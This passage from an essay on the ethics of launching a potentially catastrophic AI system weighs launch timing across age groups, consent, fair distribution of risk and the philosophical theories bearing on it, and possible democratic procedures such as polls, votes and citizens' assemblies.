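The oldest and youngest of these people disagree about when to launch by more than 12 years if safety improves slowly, but by less than one year if it improves very fast. Faster safety research therefore makes it easier for old and young to agree on a date, as well as making the launch safer.

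Bostrom's model of the average person probably overstates the harm of a short delay. It uses a constant death rate of 1 in 40 a year, which would mean 200 million deaths a year among eight billion people. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or less than 0.8% of the population, because most people with 40 years left will not die in the next few. At this lower rate, with the risk falling by 10% a year, the best time to launch is when the risk reaches about 6%, compared with 19% in his model. The death rate among people now alive would rise as they aged, so the right rate to use for a long delay is somewhat higher. Even so, starting from a 20% risk, the best wait would be several years rather than eight months.

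No delay can help everyone, since some people will die tomorrow whatever the developers decide. But a treatment that slowed ageing would remove much of the conflict between old and young. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that age-related decline will drop by 90% within five years, even without superintelligence. They could then wait 50 years for a much safer launch, with no greater risk of dying than they now face over ten years. Most old people would have nearly as much reason to wait as the young.

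## Consent and a say in the decision

Old and young people would choose different launch dates for a dangerous AI system, and rich and poor people might accept different levels of risk. Now, a few companies decide for all of them. The overlap argument shows at most that the people who benefit from AI also bear its risks, which does not give them a say in the decision.

Consenting to a decision is different from having a say in it. A patient can prevent surgery by refusing consent, but a voter has a say and may still have to live with a result they opposed.

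### Seven questions about a risky decision

Hansson and another philosopher, Hermansson, developed the model of three roles, which includes seven questions about how the roles relate to one another. *Agent-Centred Nuclear Safety Principles for Small Modular Reactors* (Widyatmanto and Hillerbrand, 2026) applies these questions to nuclear power, but they suit AI just as well.

| Question | Answer for frontier AI |
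|---|---|
| How much do the people at risk benefit? | Many benefit a little and some a great deal, but others have gained nothing so far |
| Is the distribution of risks and benefits fair? | Doubtful, because a small minority owns most of the shares and everyone would die in an extinction |
| Could redistribution or compensation make it less unfair? | Yes, for the gains, but nobody could compensate the victims of an extinction |
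| How far do the people at risk decide on it? | Company leaders decide, governments set some limits, and most people have little influence |
| Do they have all the relevant information? | No, and even the developers do not know the probability of a catastrophe |
| Are there people at risk whom nobody can inform or include? | Yes, young children and future generations |
| Does the decision-maker benefit from other people's exposure? | Yes |

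The overlap argument helps answer the first two questions but does little to answer the others. One of the reactor cases shows how people can benefit from a risk and bear it without having a say in it. Indonesia has no commercial nuclear plants, and one option it is considering is an untried type of small reactor. According to Widyatmanto and Hillerbrand, the discussions have mainly been between policymakers and manufacturers. People living near such a reactor could get reliable electricity from it but would also be exposed to its dangers. They would have more control if their community democratically chose its own type of power plant.

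Widyatmanto and Hillerbrand also warn that decision-makers who benefit from exposing other people to risk may lose the public's trust. An AI company could lose that trust even if its judgement was sound, because outsiders would have reason to doubt its assurances that a system was safe.

Hansson later added experts and journalists to the analysis. Outsiders depend on both to learn how dangerous AI is, and many of the experts work for the developers. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, points out that the chance that the experts are wrong may be a dominant part of the risk for everyone else. Suppose developers estimate the risk of a launch at 1%, but an outsider sees a one in five chance that they have missed something and the real risk is 20%. The outsider should then put the risk at 4.8%, and could reasonably refuse a launch that the developers reasonably favour, even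 if both had the same to gain and lose.

### The taxi driver who asks first

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi approaching a bridge that has begun to lift for a ship. The driver asks the passengers, a family of three, whether to try jumping the gap. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. The passengers decline.

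Häggström compares the taxi driver with Sam Altman, who was then deciding whether to release OpenAI's GPT-5, and sees three differences. The passengers know the probability of a crash, while nobody has a reliable figure for the risk from AI. The possible good and the possible harm are both vastly greater with AI. The driver also asks permission, whereas Altman had asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives he might be risking. Häggström thinks all three differences give Altman a stronger duty of restraint than the driver has.

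Suppose a driver could save everyone in the car five minutes by jumping a gap in a bridge, at the risk of a crash that would kill them all. The driver shares fully in both the gain and the risk, but few people would say that this entitles the driver to make the jump without asking the passengers.

However, the example doesn't test consent alone, because the jump is also a terrible risk for the passengers. A passenger with 40 years left would lose nearly five months of life on average to save five minutes. If instead a fire were spreading towards the car, and everyone in it had a 10% chance of dying if they waited, the jump would improve everyone's chances. The driver should jump without asking if the fire is seconds away, but should still ask if they have ten minutes, because the passengers may doubt the estimate and their lives are at stake. Bostrom's comparison of AI with surgery suggests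 that humanity's situation is more like the one with the fire. Even if he is right, AI companies have had years to ask.

Häggström cites the first nuclear test, in July 1945, as a precedent. Some physicists had worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them studied the question and found this very unlikely, but they still described further work as "highly desirable" in their report. The scientists at the test site would have died with everyone else, and they went ahead without asking the rest of the world. Wartime secrecy made asking impossible, but a company that announces its next product doesn't have that excuse.

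### Drivers, pilots and homeowners

People accept many risks from one another without formally agreeing to them. Fletcher (1972) argues in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* that, as a matter of fairness, victims have a right to compensation if the risk that injured them was greater than, and different in kind from, the risks they imposed on the person who created it. Two motorists, or two pilots in the same airspace, endanger each other about equally, so neither owes the other compensation for an ordinary accident. But a pilot also endangers people in the houses below, who pose no comparable risk to the pilot, so the pilot must pay for any damage on the ground, even after flying carefully.

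Each AI developer could cause a catastrophe that kills the others, so they endanger one another as the two pilots do. The risk they impose on everyone else is one-sided, like the risk a pilot flying over houses imposes on the people inside. A farmer who has never used a chatbot, for example, does nothing that could kill an AI company's staff.

The pilot will probably die in any crash that destroys a house, and so may be in more danger than the people living there. Those people may also fly. Neither fact makes the risk reciprocal for Fletcher, because he compares the risks people impose on one another, regardless of the risks they impose on themselves. Showing that AI developers share the danger therefore does not show that the risk they impose is reciprocal, as it is among motorists.

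However, Fletcher's theory is about who should pay for harm, and the law lets aircraft fly over houses without asking the owners. He discusses a 1910 case in which a captain kept a ship tied to someone else's dock during a two-day storm, causing $500 of damage. The court agreed that leaving would have been foolhardy, but still awarded the dock's owner compensation. An AI company could similarly argue that it may go ahead without consent if it pays for any harm. That would be a reasonable answer to Hugging Face after the break-in, but it fails for extinction, as liability in general does.

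Slavny (2024), in *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*, finds no compelling moral reason to base liability on whether risks are reciprocal. He argues that it matters more how far each party could have avoided the risk and who benefits from the activity. If we apply these considerations to AI, the benefits help the developers' case to the extent that they spread widely. But avoidability counts against developers, because they can avoid the risk by not launching a system, while a person on the other side of the world can do nothing about it.

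### A system that works to each person's advantage

Hansson starts from the idea that people have a right not to be put at risk by others. The right must have exceptions, because otherwise nobody could drive a car through a town. He tries a series of rules for deciding which exceptions to allow.

| Exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if | Problem |
|---|---|
| The benefit to anyone outweighs the risk | It lets one person suffer for another's gain |
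| The benefit to the exposed person outweighs the risk | It would forbid most traffic, since a stranger's driving does not help a pedestrian |
| As above, or people share the same risk and the arrangement benefits the exposed person overall | It does not allow people to exchange different kinds of risk |
| The risk is part of a social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage | It allows one class to live in safety while another does the dangerous work for a tiny gain |
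| The system is also equitable | Hansson's preliminary answer, which he says needs more detail |

The fourth rule allows for indirect exchanges. A factory near your home might endanger you to make something you never buy, while a distant factory endangers other people to make something you use. You and those people may all be better off overall, even though neither factory passes the test by itself.

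Hansson's final rule is a promising basis for the overlap argument because it requires mutual advantage but not each person's agreement. But it requires more than total benefits that outweigh total risks. A developer would have to justify the risk to each exposed person, including the graduate who cannot find work and the farmer in a region where few people use AI. The developer could point to future medicines that would reach them both. Whether that is enough depends on how likely the medicines are, how soon they would come, and whether the two would get a fair share of AI's other benefits.

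The two-class society is only partly like the world with AI. Its upper class escapes the danger, but AI company leaders could not escape an extinction. These leaders resemble the upper class more closely in how much they gain.

A risk that falls on everyone, as extinction risk does, is also fairer in one way, because it singles nobody out. Hansson illustrates this with a gas leak at a factory. The manager can send in the only qualified repairman, who has a 90% chance of dying, or release the gas and expose each of 10,000 neighbours to a 0.1% chance of death. Releasing the gas would kill ten people on average, against 0.9 for sending in the repairman. Hansson thinks a rational manager could still release it, to avoid treating one person so unfairly.

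But an exchange of many small risks is safer for society than a single enormous one. Hansson explains that minimising expected deaths works reliably as a road safety policy because there are many accidents, so chance variations even out. No number of good decisions elsewhere could offset a nuclear war. The same is true of an extinction caused by AI, which would end the system of exchanges and kill everyone it was supposed to benefit.

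### Arguments from each person's prospects

Contractualism, a theory developed mainly by the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, holds that an action is right if it can be justified to every person it affects. It does not allow many small benefits to add up and outweigh one person's death. The philosopher Johann Frick applies the theory to risk by asking how good each person's prospects are before anyone knows the outcome. In *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, Rüger (2018) explains Frick's view with an example in which a virus will kill a million children unless they get one of three vaccines.

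| Vaccine | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 | Every child survives with one leg permanently paralysed |
| 2 | Each child has a 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying |
| 3 | 999,000 children survive unharmed and 1,000 known children die |

If a healthy life is worth 10 to a child and life with a paralysed leg is worth 8, vaccine 2 is worth 9.99 to each child and vaccine 1 only 8. Frick would therefore choose vaccine 2, although about 1,000 children will die. Whatever happens, we could tell each child that "we did what was in your own best interest". We could not say this to the 1,000 known victims of vaccine 3, so Frick would choose vaccine 1 over vaccine 3.

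This is probably the best philosophical case for deploying AI without individual consent. If AI raised everyone's prospects, a developer could offer each person the same justification that each of the children could be given. Deploying AI might even be easier to accept than the vaccine. Some contractualists reject vaccine 2 because it is virtually certain to kill somebody, whereas a pure gamble on extinction might well leave everyone alive.

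But the patients in the example are children, so someone else has to choose for them. An adult could reply that the developer should have asked for consent, as a surgeon would have to.

People's prospects also differ. In the earlier example, a launch would add 20 years to every life if it succeeded. At a 40% risk, a person with ten years left would gain eight years on average, while a person with sixty left would lose twelve. At a 30% risk, the older person would gain eleven and the younger would lose four. If we measure complaints in expected years, the younger person has the stronger complaint at 40% and the older person has it at 30%. Frick's approach would then reject the launch at 40% and allow it at 30%, however many people were in each group. The younger person would still lose years on average at 30%, so nobody could tell them that the launch was in their best interest.

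Endörfer thinks it is often indefensible to ban a highly beneficial activity that harms some people, and that compensation is likely to be an important part of any compromise. For a risk of extinction, a developer would have to compensate younger people in advance, perhaps with money or better medical care.

Rüger objects that Frick's approach makes too much depend on whether we know who the victims are. In one of his examples, a villain holds 26 hostages in separate boxes. You must let him either kill the one hostage whose box is made of ordinary glass, or injure the other 25, leaving each with a life worth 9.5 out of 10. If you can see who is in the weak box, you should save that person under contractualism. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of being in the weak box. Each hostage's prospects are slightly better if the villain kills (about 9.62) than if he injures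 the others (about 9.52), so under Frick's approach you would let the one die. Rüger sees no reason why opaque glass should make that difference.

This matters for AI disasters that would kill some people and spare others. A company that did not know who was most likely to die could justify the risk more easily than one that had found out, which would discourage safety research. Frick's discussion of a similar case suggests an answer. Finding the victims in that case would require a very expensive test, so we can honestly say that we did all that could reasonably be expected. An AI company could not say this about pandemics, because COVID-19 figures already show that groups such as farm workers died at much higher rates than average.

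Other philosophers imagine people agreeing on the rules of a society before they know their place in it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), John Harsanyi thought they would choose the society with the best average prospects, and John Rawls thought they would make the worst position as good as possible. If a launch raised average life expectancy but left the worst-off group with even shorter lives, Harsanyi's people would accept it and Rawls's would refuse. The entry concludes that the thought experiment adds little to our means of judging real risks. It is also a poor substitute for asking real people, because Harsanyi and Rawls draw different answers from it.

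### Forced exchanges

A government that restricts AI for people's own good may also be ignoring what they want. *The value of a statistical life* (Sunstein, 2013) describes safety regulation as a "forced exchange", in which people must buy protection whether or not they think it is worth the price. Suppose everyone would pay at most $60 to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk of cancer from drinking water, and a new rule removes the risk but adds $100 to every water bill. If people are well informed, the rule makes each of them $40 worse off by their own judgement.

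Sunstein calls cases "Easy Cases" when the people a rule protects pay its full cost. Cases are harder when someone else pays most of it. For example, a safety rule that protects poor workers and raises prices for wealthy customers may do more good than harm even when its dollar cost exceeds its dollar benefit.

AI safety rules could differ in who bears the burden. A rule that raised the price of chatbots or delayed new medicines would burden the people it protected. If the cost came out of company profits, most of it would fall on the richest tenth of households, but the rule would protect everyone. A regulator might then be right to impose the rule even if it failed an ordinary cost-benefit test.

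In the Easy Cases, Sunstein would ideally let the level of protection vary with what different people are willing to pay. Nobody can do this for a global risk. Suppose a rule would cost each person $80, and half the population would pay up to $60 for the protection and the other half up to $120. The average is $90, so the rule passes a cost-benefit test, but half the population will be in a forced exchange either way. If the government adopts the rule, the first half has to pay more than the protection is worth to them, and if the government drops it, the other half has to go without protection they would pay for.

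An AI launch can also be a forced exchange, in which people have to give up some safety in return for benefits. People usually demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it. In Sunstein's example, someone would pay $25 to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk but would want $100 to accept a new one. Suppose an AI system carries that risk and is worth $80 to each person. Whether people with these preferences reject the system or keep it depends on who needs whose permission. If people are entitled to their present safety, they will reject it, because the $80 benefit is less than the $100 they would want for taking the risk. If the developer is entitled to launch, people will keep it, because they would not give up $80 to avoid a risk they would pay only $25 to remove.

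Sunstein notes that this gap seems to disappear in studies of wages for dangerous jobs. But those jobs usually carry risks between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000, and it is hard to say what we can infer from a worker's wages about a 10% chance of human extinction.

### Vetoes, delays and people who already use AI

If every person could veto AI, somebody would, and the same rule would have stopped most earlier technologies. Hansson warns of "a society of stalemates" in which people could stop each other from driving or heating their houses with coal. Häggström accepts the point. In his 2025 paper, he writes that medical consent fits large engineering projects badly, and asks instead for democratic consent from the population as a whole. In his 2026 essay on Bostrom and Amodei, he proposes "a solid majority of the world's population" as a reasonable minimum, and calls Bostrom's failure to mention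 consent at all elitist.

A supporter of Bostrom could answer that a delay also affects people who never agreed to it. An 85-year-old who might have lived for centuries will die during a ten-year pause without having been asked. But those who launch AI create a new danger, while those who delay it do not cause old age, and Hansson's right concerns risks that come from other people's actions. Still, a government that banned a finished cure would also be acting, and its victims would have a serious complaint. Requiring unanimous consent for both the launch and the delay would rule out both, so it cannot settle the matter, whereas a vote treats the two sides alike.

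The other common reply is that people have accepted AI by using it. An airline passenger who buys a ticket accepts the ordinary risks of flying. But a chatbot user cannot avoid an AI catastrophe by giving up the chatbot, just as a homeowner cannot stop planes from passing overhead by not flying.

Suppose AI carries a 10% risk of extinction, and each of 700 million users is responsible for an equal share of it. A user who stopped using AI would lower the probability of extinction by about one in seven billion. If they valued their own life at $10 million, that reduction would be worth about a seventh of a cent to them, while chatbots are worth about $1,500 a year to an average American user. Someone who would vote against the 10% risk at almost any price could therefore keep using AI without contradicting themselves.

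Using today's chatbots also does not show that people consent to more dangerous future systems. Many people use AI because their employer requires it, and many others do not use it at all. Use is very weak evidence that people accept the danger, though it is good evidence that they find the tools helpful, which supports the part of the overlap argument about benefits.

### What opinion polls can show

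Polls are a more direct way to learn what people want. In the Future of Life Institute's American poll, 64% wanted no superintelligence until it is provably safe, and they can hardly be counted as consenting to what the companies were doing.

It is less clear what the respondents would accept instead. "Provably safe" could mean zero risk, which no technology achieves, or just very strong evidence of safety. Someone who would accept a 1% risk in return for a cure for cancer and someone who opposes any risk could both agree with the statement. Answers to a question about superintelligence are also weak evidence of whether people want the next ordinary chatbot.

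Häggström expects that the average person would find it absurd to be asked what risk of dying in an AI disaster they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000. He may be right, but this is a guess, and the answer could depend heavily on the wording. For example, a poll could ask people how much they would pay to remove a risk from AI or how much they would want for accepting one. In Sunstein's illustration, the second amount is four times the first. Sunstein also points out that people's answers to hypothetical questions about unfamiliar risks may be unreliable.

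A useful poll would state the benefits, the probability of catastrophe and the effect of waiting, vary each of them, and report the results by age, income and country. The models predict that old and poor people should often accept more risk than young and well-off people. A single total for the United States cannot test that prediction and leaves out most of the people at risk.

### What would count as a say

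In *Risk and asymmetry in development ethics*, Jonker proposes a "Participation Principle", which requires that the people affected by a risky decision take part in making it. Jonker is writing about economic development in poorer countries, where outsiders often make such decisions. For AI, the principle would cover everyone, but it does not specify how they should take part or how many must agree.

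Suppose five people have acceptable-risk thresholds of 0%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 40%. The highest risk they would approve depends on the voting rule.

| People who must agree | Highest risk they approve |
|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 5% |
| 4 of 5 | 1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0% |

Under simple majority rule, two of the five would face a 5% risk of death that they had voted against. That would be a heavy burden to place on a minority, and it is a good reason to require Häggström's "solid" majority. But requiring a larger majority also gives more power to those who prefer to wait, to the disadvantage of people who cannot.

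Voters would need to approve a total amount of risk instead of judging each product separately. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest risk of extinction from AI that a person would accept, and puts his own at 2%. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model. If every release carried a 2% risk, the chance of extinction would pass 50% after 35 releases. To keep the total at 2%, each of the 35 could carry only about 0.06%, and competing companies would have to share that 2% total.

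Ordinary legislation is the most practical way to give people a say, because legislatures already exist and can enforce their decisions. Voters would have real influence if a law limited risk, required developers to show that they had met the limit, and let a regulator stop a launch. But voters choose a candidate for many reasons, and someone who cares most about taxes may unintentionally help elect an opponent of AI safety rules. Häggström therefore wants elections in which AI risk is the central issue and voters are well informed. He adds that democratic consent would be necessary even if AI were safe, because the companies' plans would still transform work and much of society. The overlap argument tends to count such changes as benefits, but some people may not want them.

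A referendum would separate AI from other issues, but a yes-or-no question would have the same wording problems as a poll, and well-funded campaigns could mislead voters. A citizens' assembly deals better with this, because its randomly chosen members spend several days or weeks hearing and discussing evidence before making recommendations. They could consider different levels of risk and explain their reasons. However, whoever picked the experts would have a lot of influence over the result, and a government could ignore the recommendations. An assembly would give the public more of a say if the government had to hold a vote on its proposals before a launch.

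None of these national procedures would include most of the people at risk. The United States and China together have a little over a fifth of the world's population, so even an agreement that all their citizens supported would leave out nearly four people in five. An international treaty could include many more, though some governments would sign it without asking their citizens. A global citizens' assembly of 100 people chosen at random would include about four Americans. It could show governments what a fair sample of humanity thinks after hearing the evidence, but it could not enforce anything.

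Young children and future generations could not take part in any of these procedures, so someone would have to represent them. They have the most years to lose, and living adults will tend to give those years too little weight when they vote. A stricter standard for approving irreversible risks would partly protect them.
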